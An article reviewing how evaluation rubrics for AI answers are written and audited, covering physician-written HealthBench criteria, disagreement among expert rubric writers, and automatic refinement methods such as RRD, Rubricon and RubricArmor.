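These checks find many of the same faults in expert-written rubrics as in model-written ones. Some of the criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench Professional combine several requirements. Splitting those criteria changes a model's average score by up to about three points, though it rarely changes which model ranks higher. Two clinicians who write separate rubrics for the same case also rank the same answers quite differently. Expert authorship is good evidence that the medicine or law in a rubric is correct, but much weaker evidence that the rubric scores answers well.

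### An audit of physician-written criteria

The most thorough audit is *Are We Grading Properly?*, which Dixit and Hosseini published in September 2026. They used the eight-category version of *RIFT* to look for faults in HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 criteria for 525 conversations. They had GPT-5.4 examine each criterion separately, then compared five language models as detectors and also reported the faults that a majority of them found.

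| Fault | Share of criteria flagged by GPT-5.4 | Share flagged by a majority of five detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% | 55.9% |
| Subjective language | 40.7% | 16.4% |
| Non-atomic | 29.6% | 11.3% |
| Ungrounded verification | 23.3% | 20.6% |

The detectors often disagreed about which criteria were faulty. Their average agreement (kappa) was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the fault, whereas models that graded responses against the criteria had kappas of 0.74 to 0.88. Three people who used the same categories on other rubrics reached 0.64. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how many criteria are faulty, but a criterion that most detectors flag is worth reading again.

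The highest figure, for misaligned or rigid criteria, is the hardest to interpret because this category includes requirements that the prompt didn't ask for. Adding such requirements is a large part of what experts contribute. The tenant who asked about a deposit never mentioned a penalty, so a detector might flag the solicitor's criterion about the penalty as too strict. Only a specialist can tell which flagged criteria are arbitrary and which contain knowledge that the user lacked.

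The majority also found that in 89.1% of conversations, the rubric lacked a criterion for something the prompt implied. That isn't surprising, since the rubrics averaged about two criteria per conversation.

Bundling is easier to check in HealthBench Professional because 372 of its criteria, about a third of the total, contain the phrase "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". One detector, GLM-5.3 Flash, flagged only 96 of these 372 as non-atomic, so a detector can miss bundles even when the wording makes them explicit.

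### Splitting bundled criteria

To find out whether bundling affects scores, Dixit and Hosseini used a method they call split-and-regrade. They replaced each bundled criterion with separate ones, divided its points equally among them, and had the same model grade the same responses again. If a criterion worth *P* points has *N* parts and a response meets *m* of them, then after the split

$$\text{points} = P \times \frac{m}{N}$$

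Suppose someone asks about a severe headache, and a criterion awards four points for naming at least one of four warning signs: sudden onset, a stiff neck, confusion, or weakness on one side. A response that names only the stiff neck earns all four points. After the criterion is split into four, with one point for each sign, the same response earns one point. Splitting raises the score instead if the original criterion requires all four signs, or if it deducts points for making any one of four errors.

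| Original criterion | Parts met | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 for at least one of four warning signs | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| +4 for all four warning signs | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −4 for any one of four faults | 1 | −4 | −1 |

These opposite predictions make the experiment convincing. If the grader had simply become stricter the second time, scores would have fallen for both kinds of reward.

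The results matched the predictions. On conversations that contained an "at least one" criterion, splitting lowered the average score by 8.4 points out of 100 when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded its own responses, and by 15.9 when GPT-5.4 graded those same responses. Splitting the "all of" criteria raised the average by 18.9 points on the conversations that had them. The drops came mainly from responses that had met only part of a list. For 52 of 219 "at least one" criteria that the researchers could split automatically, the response met exactly one part.

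The effect on a whole benchmark is smaller, because most conversations have no bundled criterion and the two kinds partly cancel out. Six models answered the same 512 conversations, and two graders scored every response. Splitting every bundle lowered the models' scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points and left their order unchanged under both graders. When Dixit and Hosseini added a seventh model, on a smaller set of conversations, two models that were 0.3 points apart swapped places under one grader. Bundling therefore matters little here for finding the best model, but it could affect whether a model reaches a score of 50 required for deployment, because several points may depend on how the physicians phrased their lists.

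On MentalHealthBench, whose criteria also came from experts, splitting instead raised scores in seven of eight combinations of model and grader, by 0.24 to 1.75 points. Only three of the changes were clearly larger than chance, and the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Penalties make up 53% of MentalHealthBench's "at least one" criteria, compared with 11% on HealthBench Professional.

Some model-written criteria are bundled too. A language model wrote LiveMedBench's criteria from reference answers. These criteria don't use fixed phrases, so the researchers looked for bundles with a set of grammatical rules and estimated that 7% to 19% of the criteria are bundled. For HealthBench Professional, the estimate is roughly 24% to 30%, based on two models that audited a sample of the splits and accepted 74% and 91% of them. The physicians therefore seem to have bundled criteria more often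 than the model did. Bundling also mattered less on LiveMedBench, where splitting the criteria changed scores by less than a point even on affected cases.

A change in score doesn't show that the physicians' rule was wrong. They may have written "at least one" because one warning sign is enough to send the user to a doctor, in which case a response shouldn't lose three points for leaving out the other signs. "All of" can also be right, because an instruction to take a drug with food, twice a day, for seven days is of little use if the duration is missing. Dixit and Hosseini say that clinicians would have to decide which scoring better reflects the quality of a response. They tested only bundling this way, so the effect of the other faults on these benchmarks' scores is unknown.

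### Faults that other researchers ran into

Tkachenko and colleagues reviewed many datasets for good expert-written rubrics to compare with their model-written ones. One was ProfBench, which covers tasks that require professional knowledge. They kept its finance, consulting and physics rubrics but dropped all the chemistry ones. Some chemistry criteria were vague or hedged, and others were inconsistent about numerical precision. For example, a rubric might accept "about 3" for one quantity and insist on 3.17 for another without a scientific reason. They don't report how many chemistry criteria had these problems.

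They also removed every HealthBench, PRBench and ProfBench rubric with fewer than ten criteria, to reduce ties. Published figures for how well generated rubrics agree with expert rubrics may therefore cover only the better expert rubrics.

Tkachenko and colleagues planned to use HealthBench's human-written answers as reference answers, but changed their minds after finding that these answers don't score highly under the benchmark's physician-written rubrics. The answers may have been hurried or incomplete. The rubrics may also reward more content than a good doctor would include, since a physician who lists everything an answer could usefully contain isn't deciding what to leave out. Model-written rubrics had a similar problem with published papers, scoring a model's summary above the expert's own section. If HealthBench's rubrics share this problem, they will favor long, thorough chatbot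 answers over concise ones from doctors. Testing this would require clinicians to compare the two kinds of answers without seeing the rubric.

Some faults appear only when someone applies a criterion to a response. Independent experts had approved 93.9% of PRBench's criteria after reading them. In *RAR^2* (2026), experts applied PRBench criteria to responses and judged that the criterion did not apply to the response in 13% to 15% of the sampled pairs. For instance, a criterion about how a response explains the court fee may make no sense for a response that sensibly advises against going to court. Such a criterion can be correct, which may be why reviewers who only read it see nothing wrong.

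*GAPS* (2025) makes the more basic objection that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted criteria without clearly explaining why one mattered more than another or linking them to medical evidence. This is consistent with the weak relationship between experts' weights and a simulated panel's ratings described in the previous section. *GAPS* has a competing interest, because it proposes a rival benchmark that generates criteria from clinical guidelines. Guidelines also leave out many details that matter for a particular patient. Still, recording a source and a reason for each criterion would take little effort and would let a second physician check the first one's judgment.

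### How much do experts differ when they write separately?

RubricBench gave no baseline for how closely two sets of human criteria agree. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) provides one for medical notes. The study used Hyperscribe, which turns recordings of medical consultations into entries in the patient's record. Two clinicians independently wrote a rubric for each of 823 cases. A language model then used both rubrics to score ten notes per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe.

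The researchers compared the two rankings of each set of ten notes using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings put every pair of notes in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. The median tau was between 0.38 and 0.57, depending on the version. Without ties, that would mean the two clinicians' rubrics put 69% to 79% of pairs in the same order. The differences between the rankings come almost entirely from the rubrics, because the same model applied both and usually gave a note the same score when regrading it.

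Experts writing rubrics separately might disagree even more in other settings, because every rubric in this study had to include one criterion about completeness and one about not repeating the patient's record, and the median rubric had only five criteria. Clinicians could also begin with a starter rubric.

Shah and colleagues tested each rubric before accepting it. A clinician picked the best and worst of three to five notes and then wrote the criteria. The rubric passed only if the best note scored higher than the worst across three rounds of scoring. Of the 5,797 rubrics that clinicians created, 3,060 passed, which is low given that the clinicians had already seen both notes. Some of the failed rubrics may have been early drafts, and the scoring model may have misapplied others, but an expert can know which answer is better and still write criteria that don't reproduce that judgment.

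OpenAI's o3 also wrote a rubric for each case. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, o3's rankings agreed less well with a clinician's (0.34 to 0.44) than the second clinician's did (0.47 to 0.57). The comparison gave the clinicians an advantage because they had seen sample notes and their rubrics had passed the test, while the researchers used o3's rubrics unfiltered. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the study and employed or contracted four of its authors.

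Experts agree much more when they review a shared list. In *TN-Eval* (2025), a therapist with more than 20 years of experience helped develop criteria for therapy notes, and four others checked them. The four agreed well on the relative importance of the criteria, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.68. They might have produced quite different lists if they had each written their own.

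High agreement can also partly reflect chance. For *ConRub-Med* (2026), two medical experts judged whether 272 model-generated criteria were clinically relevant. They agreed on 93%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.475. Those figures imply that the experts would have agreed on about 87% by chance, because both approved nearly everything. PRBench's 93.9% agreement is not corrected for chance.

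Physicians often disagree even when they grade with identical criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found split verdicts in 22.5% of cases graded on HealthBench's shared criteria. Unusually strict or lenient physicians account for little of this disagreement. Which physician gave the grade explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Differences between the criteria explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, so better wording alone probably wouldn't help much. But the odds of a split verdict were about two and a half times higher when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. Adding missing details to the prompt, such as the patient's age or medical history, could reduce some disagreement.

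Language models also write rubrics inconsistently. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), the same model wrote three rubrics for each programming task from the same instructions. The rubrics were similar in length and gave nearly the same weight to each broad quality. Yet the score for a given piece of code varied about four times as much between rubrics as it did when the judge regraded it with the same rubric (standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.020). Averaging scores across several rubrics would reduce this variation, and could do the same for rubrics written by two clinicians.

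### Criteria that change once people see the answers

An expert can also come to disagree with their own earlier criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) named this "criteria drift". Shankar and colleagues asked nine people who build software with language models to evaluate a system that picked out well-known names from tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to do some grading to work out what those criteria were.

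Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of these two also gave bad grades to outputs they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

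The participants were developers working for at most 40 minutes on a simple task, so the study doesn't show how much a physician's standards drift. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* studied five dietitians and five maths teachers, who wrote criteria from the prompt alone and then revised or added to them after reading three model outputs. At first the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the wording was understandable, but after seeing the outputs they wrote an average of 4.2 each. One dietitian considered the diets recommended in one output potentially harmful and added a criterion to exclude them.

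That addition is a clear improvement because it catches a real error that the expert hadn't predicted. Other changes are harder to defend. For example, one expert required a bulleted list after reading outputs that had them. Experts, lay users and models all began writing criteria about features the outputs already had, so their criteria became more alike. People who write a rubric after seeing only one chatbot's outputs may therefore reward features typical of that chatbot.

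Relaxing a rule from "all proper nouns" to "most" carries a similar risk. The original rule may have been unreasonable, or the participants may have lowered their standard to fit a weak model. An evaluator can investigate by testing both versions of the rubric on new responses from a different system. The evaluator also needs to rescore responses graded before the change. Otherwise, a later system could appear better only because it was graded under an easier rule.

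Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, since new outputs keep raising new questions. A method from *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) can at least measure how much they shift. People rated research ideas on two occasions, and each person rated the same control idea both times. If someone's rating of the control falls from 6 to 5 while their rating of the AI system's ideas stays at 5, the person has probably become stricter, and the system's ideas have improved by about one point. Rubric writers could check for the same drift by regrading a few fixed responses.

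### When strong models pass everything

As Hyperscribe improved, its median score under the clinicians' rubrics rose from about 84% to 95%. For the last three versions, at least a quarter of the notes got full marks, so the rubrics couldn't rank those notes against each other. Agreement between the two clinicians' rubrics fell from 0.47–0.57 to 0.38–0.43, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the notes becoming harder to tell apart.

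Over the same period, agreement between o3's rubrics and the clinicians' rose to between 0.42 and 0.46, matching or exceeding the agreement between clinicians. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to better model-written rubrics. However, they report generating only one per case, which suggests that the same rubrics scored all seven versions. If so, only the notes changed between versions. The later versions still produced some very poor notes, perhaps with obvious faults that any rubric would catch. The result is therefore weak evidence that o3 had become as good as a clinician at writing criteria.

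*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) treats a benchmark as saturated when the differences between the top models are too small to distinguish from noise. The remedy depends on the cause. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* describes a role-play test that used a vague criterion, "logical coherence" scored from 1 to 5. A redesigned rubric widened the gap between the same two models on the same scenarios, so the old rubric had obscured a real difference. In another area, a redesign didn't help because the models behaved alike, and telling them apart would require harder prompts.

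Narrower criteria can sometimes help a rubric tell responses apart. *RuACT* (2026) examined medical criteria that nearly every response from a small model met. Finer scoring found some variation in quality on 71% of them. Replacing these criteria with narrower ones increased the contrast between scores on new responses from 0.053 to 0.365. A language model judged the quality, though, so some of the new contrast may reflect differences that a doctor wouldn't care about.

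HealthBench Professional's scores barely separated original answers from copies in which Farrow and colleagues had planted a clinical error. The benchmark is far from saturated, as the best of the six models in the bundling experiment scored only 54% to 56%. But low scores show only that models don't meet the criteria the physicians wrote, so a benchmark can be hard for every current model and still fail to detect a dangerous mistake.

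## Can automatic refinement make model-written rubrics as good as expert ones?

Automatic refinement improves model-written rubrics, but no study has shown that it makes them as good as expert ones. The best refined rubrics still rank answers quite differently from expert rubrics, and on RubricBench's misleading pairs they pick the preferred response only about 60% of the time. The most successful refinement methods test a draft rubric on actual answers and then fix the problems they find.

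### Splitting broad criteria

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, by William Shen and colleagues at Meta, introduces Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which splits criteria that many answers meet into narrower ones. A model first reads the prompt and eight sample answers, then drafts a rubric. Whenever more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower criteria.

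Two filters then check the proposals. One discards a criterion if it favors answers from a weaker model (Llama 3 8B) over answers from a stronger one (GPT-4o), and the other does so if an existing criterion covers at least 70% of its meaning. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The last step sets the weights. Overlapping criteria repeat each other's mistakes, so adding more of them helps less and less. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that a rubric picks the wrong answer. If all *m* criteria are equally informative and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, the limit depends on

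$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

which is roughly the number of independent criteria that the rubric is worth. Twenty criteria with no correlation are worth 20, but twenty with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 3. RRD therefore gives overlapping criteria less weight. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is unrelated to both, the first two get a weight of about 0.75 each and the third gets 1.

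The table shows how often GPT-4o, as the judge, chose the better answer. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions, and PPE supplied about 10,200 pairs that people had compared on a public website.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
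| RRD with equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| RRD with weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone were worse than no rubric, including when Llama 3.1 405B was the judge. The score of 42.9% is below random guessing. Misleading criteria could cause that, as could ties if the researchers counted them as wrong choices.

On JudgeBench, most of the improvement came from showing the model sample answers, not from splitting or filtering. RRD reached 73.3% with samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. JudgeBench's questions have right answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably answered more of them correctly than GPT-4o. RRD's rubric for one legal question states the rule of evidence that decides it, although the model was instructed not to give away the answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowledge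 in the stronger model's answers.

Splitting criteria can also go too far. One PPE user wanted a sales email for a website-speed service, "as short as possible". The first draft of the rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final version had 30, too many for any short email to meet. They called for an analogy, a case study, a free audit, the technologies involved and the steps of the service, and two of them covered search rankings. The word limit was gone, leaving only a vague criterion about concise language.

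### Comparing a strong model with a weak one

In October 2026, Tkachenko and colleagues built on RRD's first filter in Rubricon. They measure each criterion's strong–weak edge, which is the stronger model's pass rate minus the weaker model's:

$$e = p_{\text{strong}} - p_{\text{weak}}$$

Each prompt gets five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama 3.1 8B, and the judge checks every answer three times. For example, a criterion might require an answer about paracetamol to give a limit of 8 tablets in 24 hours. If GPT-5.1's answers meet it in 12 of 15 verdicts and Llama's in 3 of 9, the criterion's edge is the difference between the two pass rates, 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47.

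Rubricon then works in three stages:

1. **Draft.** GPT-5.1 writes five rubrics after reading the prompt and the stronger model's answers. Rubricon keeps the one whose criteria have the highest average edge.
2. **Add.** The model takes useful criteria from the other four drafts and adds one for any stated requirement that the rubric misses. It also writes some deliberately bad answers and one answer meant to meet every criterion. A reviewer that can't see the rubric lists the faults in these answers, and the model turns them into new criteria.
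3. **Prune.** Rubricon removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, and any that an evasive answer could pass.

The second and third stages then run once more.

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the rubrics on four benchmarks with expert-written criteria: HealthBench, PRBench, ProfBench and ACE, which covers consumer tasks such as shopping and cooking. For each task, they scored eight new answers with both the generated rubric and the expert one, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.359 for an ordinary draft and 0.428 for the finished rubric.

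Choosing the draft with the highest average edge added only 0.005. The biggest gain in the first round, 0.026, came from the deliberately bad answers. Pruning added 0.013 in the first round and 0.028 in the second, but pruning uses both the edge and the check for evasive answers, so it isn't clear how much the edge contributed.

Chance has a large effect on an edge calculated from eight answers. Suppose both models meet a criterion half the time. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, there is a 38% chance that the edge will fall below −0.10 and Rubricon will delete the criterion. Judging each answer three times doesn't help, because the luck comes from which answers the models happened to write.

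### When the stronger model is wrong

A criterion's edge is useful only if the stronger model is better at what the criterion tests. In the RubricBench example about savings, the human criteria required the response to ask for the missing interest rate. Suppose GPT-5.1 asks for it in one of its five answers and guesses in the rest, while the weaker model asks in two of its three. The criterion's edge would be 0.20 − 0.67 = −0.47, so Rubricon would delete the requirement that matters most. A model trained on the remaining criteria could then learn to guess the rate instead of asking for it.

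Shen and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their filter, warning that people may prefer caution, brevity, admitted uncertainty or a refusal where a stronger model does something else. In those areas, they recommend turning the filter off or comparing several strong models. Comparing models won't help if they all share the same habit.

Choosing a draft by its average edge also works against one of Rubricon's aims, which is to write criteria that will still be useful for future models. A criterion that no current model can meet has an edge of zero, so it lowers its draft's average.

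### What does a correlation of 0.43 mean?

The table compares Rubricon with other methods. The first results column shows the average across the four benchmarks, and the second shows accuracy on RubricBench, excluding pairs whose scores differ by 0.10 or less.

| Method | Correlation with expert rubrics | Accuracy on RubricBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | 0.167 | 57.5% |
| Generator trained by Lv and colleagues | 0.246 | 52.9% |
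| AI agent free to choose its own procedure | 0.318 | 59.3% |
| RRD | 0.393 | 58.7% |
| Rubricon | 0.428 | 59.8% |

The accuracies of the last three methods are too close to tell apart, since each has a standard error of almost 2 points. Rubricon led more consistently in correlation, ranking first on all four benchmarks. But its lead over RRD was small on the two largest benchmarks, at 0.019 on PRBench and 0.023 on HealthBench, and ProfBench had only 28 tasks.

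The first two methods were at a disadvantage because they used smaller models and received only the prompt. The other three also received sample answers, along with experts' step-by-step reasoning for PRBench and an expert-written answer for HealthBench. When Lv and colleagues' generator received the same samples and expert material, its average rose to 0.300. Rubricon's rubrics for PRBench and HealthBench therefore relied partly on experts' work. Rubricon had no expert material for ProfBench and ACE, where its correlations were 0.424 and 0.385.

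To interpret 0.428, we would need to know how well two experts' separate rubrics agree on the same answers, which Tkachenko and colleagues don't report. If that correlation were 0.45, Rubricon would be almost as good as a second expert, but if it were 0.75, Rubricon would be much worse.

The closest available evidence comes from the study of medical notes, where two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other at a median Kendall's tau of 0.38 to 0.57. If the scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to a Spearman correlation of roughly 0.54 to 0.77. This suggests that experts agree with each other more than Rubricon agrees with them, but the tasks were different, and the clinicians had seen sample notes before writing their criteria.

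Skalnes and colleagues found that the size of the correlation also depends on which models wrote the answers, although the order of the rubric generators stayed fairly stable. With only eight answers, the correlation for a single task can also vary widely. In an example about a severe peanut allergy, Rubricon's correlation with the physicians' rubric fell from 0.613 for the draft to 0.420 after adding criteria, then rose to 0.925 after pruning.

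A high correlation isn't always a sign of quality either, because it can result from copying an expert's faults. *FinAutoRubric* reports that the expert rubrics in one finance benchmark list many facts that the question doesn't request. A generator that pads its rubrics in the same way would agree more closely with those experts.

### Writing a bad answer that passes

RubricArmor, also from October 2026, uses deliberately bad answers for the whole process. Yang and colleagues start with a rubric that a model writes from the prompt alone. In the tenancy deposit example, one criterion might be "explains the rules on protecting deposits". The same model then acts as an attacker and tries to write an answer that passes every criterion but still fails the user, perhaps by saying that the landlord had 90 days to protect the deposit.

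If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the mistake is real and seriously harmful. If it is, the model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch it, such as requiring the answer to give the 30-day limit. RubricArmor accepts the change only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria remain. It runs for up to seven rounds but stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

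RubricArmor uses one model, with different instructions, as the attacker, the quality judge and the reviewer. It can therefore add facts that the model left out of the rubric, but it can't supply facts that the model lacks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the rubric.

They tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, chat and safety. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote all the rubrics in this table, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers.

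| Rubric | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt from the prompt | 70.11% |
| TICK | 71.00% |
| RRD with equal weights | 72.11% |
| RocketEval | 72.97% |
| Chasing the Tail | 73.97% |
| RubricArmor | 77.09% |

Chasing the Tail, the next best method, revises criteria until they separate answers that are all fairly good. RRD did better with adjusted weights in its own study, so the comparison is slightly unfair to it. RubricArmor's biggest gains over a single attempt were on JudgeBench's reasoning questions (53.7% to 67.1%) and mathematics questions (70.6% to 83.3%), and it gained less than 2 points on safety. Its JudgeBench rubrics grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on average, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists. But none of the nine sets has human-written rubrics, so the test can't show how close RubricArmor's rubrics come to an expert's.

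### Do models learn more from refined rubrics?

All three teams also used their rubrics to train models, rewarding answers that met more criteria. They then scored the trained models with physicians' criteria from HealthBench, which gives a partly independent test. The table converts all scores to a 100-point scale.

| Method | Trained model | Before training | Best alternative rubrics | Refined rubrics |
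|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRD | Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 59.3 | 61.7 |
| Rubricon | Qwen3.5-9B | about 61 | 70.8 | 73.9 |
| RubricArmor | Qwen3-4B | 35.3 | 37.2 | 37.9 |

The refined rubrics did best in each row, but scores from different rows aren't comparable. RRD and RubricArmor started with the same small model and tested it on the same difficult part of HealthBench, but the model scored 55.9 before training in one study and 35.3 in the other because the two teams calculated the scores differently.

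Rubricon's result is the most convincing. Its 3.1-point lead over RRD was well beyond chance, and the lead was similar when two other judges scored the same answers. Both methods had access to a human-written answer for each training prompt, so that access does not explain the lead. RubricArmor wrote its rubrics for everyday chatbot requests, so its gain on medical questions shows that the training carried over to a new subject. However, its gain over TICK, a much simpler method, was less than a point.

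Shen and colleagues also report that the training reward rose by up to 160% with RRD and by 10% to 20% with other rubrics. That comparison is weak evidence about quality, since each training run was scored with its own rubrics. A rubric that gives low scores at first leaves more room for a large percentage increase.

None of these experiments compares the refined rubrics with expert ones as training material. Tkachenko and colleagues trained on the physicians' HealthBench rubrics to choose their settings, but they report comparing only Rubricon and RRD. Adding a model trained on the physicians' rubrics to that comparison would show how much of the benefit of expert criteria Rubricon provides.

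### Does more computation help?

Zhang and colleagues found on RubricBench that neither sampling up to 32 rubrics nor repeatedly revising one made much difference, but Rubricon's two rounds of refinement raised the correlation with expert rubrics from 0.364 to 0.428. These results are compatible because the two methods gave the model different information. On RubricBench, the model generated criteria from the instruction alone, so it had no new information for another attempt. Rubricon showed the model how its criteria scored real answers.

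RubricArmor tests this explanation more directly. When the model only described possible flaws, without writing an answer that contained them, accuracy was 71.69%. When it wrote answers that passed the rubric but had no intended flaw, accuracy was 72.80%. When it both described flaws and wrote passing answers that contained them, accuracy was 77.09%. Asking a model to criticize its own rubric therefore helped little unless it also had to write a bad answer that demonstrated the flaw.

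Extra sampling can help, though. When Tkachenko and colleagues combined all five of their drafts, the correlation rose from 0.364 to 0.402, which is more than half of Rubricon's total gain. The combined rubrics averaged 103 criteria, compared with Rubricon's 32. Combining drafts probably helps because each one leaves out different things by chance. It can't correct a mistake that all the drafts share, and RubricBench's pairs were chosen to expose shared mistakes, such as a preference for long and tidy answers.

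Rubricon's results also don't show that refinement helps on RubricBench, because Tkachenko and colleagues report accuracy there only for the finished rubrics. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) provides better evidence. It revises a draft rubric using detailed criteria from past evaluations. The revision raised accuracy on RubricBench by 3.19 points, although the rubric's coverage of human criteria rose only from 44.6% to 46.0%. This again suggests that refinement works when it brings in outside information, but the gain is small compared with a gap of 22 to 28 points.

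### Why the accuracies aren't comparable

RubricArmor scored 77.09% and Rubricon scored 59.8%, but they were tested on different pairs, so the higher score doesn't mean RubricArmor is better. RubricArmor's pairs were easier, since a rubric written in one attempt already scored 70.11% on them.

Accuracy also depends on how the evaluator counts ties. Suppose a rubric scores the better answer higher in 45 of 100 pairs, the worse answer higher in 25, and both answers the same in 30. Its accuracy is 60% if a tie gets half credit, as in RubricArmor's test, 64% if the evaluator leaves out ties, and 45% if a tie counts as wrong.

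Rubricon's test excludes close scores as well as ties, which removed 49% of the comparisons. If Rubricon had picked winners at random in those comparisons, its overall accuracy would have been about 55%. The judges in the original RubricBench study had to pick a winner every time, so Rubricon's 59.8% isn't directly comparable with their accuracies either.

### Do newer models write better rubrics?

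GPT-5.1, which wrote Rubricon's rubrics, is well behind current models. Tkachenko and colleagues expect their method to improve as models do, but they haven't reported results with rubrics written by a newer model. Yang and colleagues tried RubricArmor with five rubric-writing models, including some newer ones, and used the same judge each time. Chat-Hard is a set of chat requests in which the worse answer departs subtly from the instructions.

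| Generator | JudgeBench, one attempt | JudgeBench, refined | Chat-Hard, one attempt | Chat-Hard, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5% | 64.8% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.1% | 73.6% | 74.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.7% | 76.1% | 75.8% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.5% | 87.5% | 74.3% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 85.4% | 86.3% | 72.6% | 78.0% |

On JudgeBench, the choice of generator mattered more than refinement. GLM-5.1's unrefined rubrics beat Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's refined ones by 12 points, probably because a model that can answer the question can put the answer in the rubric. On Chat-Hard, the generators that did best on JudgeBench wrote unrefined rubrics no better than GPT-4.1's, and refinement improved every generator's rubrics by 2 to 6 points. Refinement may therefore remain useful for open-ended requests even as models learn more facts.

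Skalnes and colleagues also ran their HealthBench editing test on whole, unrefined rubrics from Opus 5, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5.6 Terra edited its own answers until they met every generated criterion. With Opus 5's rubrics, the edited answers met only 11% of the physicians' criteria that the original answers had missed. With the other two models' rubrics, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. When answers were instead edited to fail every generated criterion, they stopped meeting 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that they had originally met.

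These rubrics were thus much better at detecting a worse answer than at showing how to improve a good one. In Rubricon's results, a model trained on generated rubrics did better on the physicians' criteria, but that model, Qwen3.5-9B, is small and had many basic faults to correct. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers probably already met most of the requirements that a generated rubric would include. Rubricon's refinement might also find more of the physicians' remaining requirements. Repeating the editing experiment with refined rubrics would test that.

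## How can experts and models share the work?

Experts and models can divide the work in several ways, but researchers have rarely compared a rubric they wrote together with one that experts or a model wrote alone. The clearest comparison comes from a training experiment in which people wrote the criteria and a model added more. Human criteria did better than model-written ones on most measures, and the combination did better still. Having a model draft each rubric and an expert edit it could be much cheaper, but its advocates haven't measured the savings.

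### Models extract criteria from an expert's article

An expert can supply the facts for a rubric without writing one. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests AI research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Its criteria come from articles that experts had already published.

They blame two faults in earlier benchmarks of this kind. In some, a model defined the criteria and experts only reviewed them, so the experts may have anchored on the model's choices. In others, people wrote the criteria but made them too coarse for a judge that lacks the relevant facts. Their example is a HealthBench criterion about common causes of muscle weakness in infants. A judge's training may cover enough medicine to apply that criterion, but it can't be expected to cover everything a research agent might find on the web.

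To avoid both faults, they looked for openly licensed reviews and reports from journals, conferences and institutions. They kept 132 articles whose conclusions someone could reach by gathering and analyzing public information, without laboratory experiments. Each article became one task. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), half the tasks are in English and half in Chinese. The 9,430 yes-or-no criteria, about 71 per task, cover information recall, analysis and presentation. Li and colleagues produced them in four stages:

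1. **Extraction.** A language model read each article and wrote a task and its criteria. Each criterion had to test a single fact or inference and state the expected content. "Gave reasons for labor loss" was too broad, so the criterion had to name the reason, a mismatch in the types of jobs available.
2. **Self-check.** A judge applied the criteria to the article they came from. If the article met fewer than 90% of the recall or analysis criteria, the model started again.
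3. **Manual revision.** Annotators removed illogical or repeated criteria and clarified ambiguous ones.
4. **Expert review.** Specialists spent more than 400 hours removing inessential criteria, correcting remaining errors and adding missing requirements.

The expert review took about 2.5 minutes per criterion, while *ResearchRubrics* took roughly an hour of total labor per criterion. This comparison makes the difference look larger than it is, because the 400 hours of expert review leave out the annotators' work and the weeks or months that the original authors spent on their articles.

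This method protects against gaps in the model's knowledge. If a published guide to tenancy deposits gives the 30-day limit, a model can copy the limit into a criterion even if it couldn't have supplied it unaided. Checking the source article against the criteria catches many invented ones, because the article won't meet them. But the check misses mistakes in the article and requirements the article leaves out.

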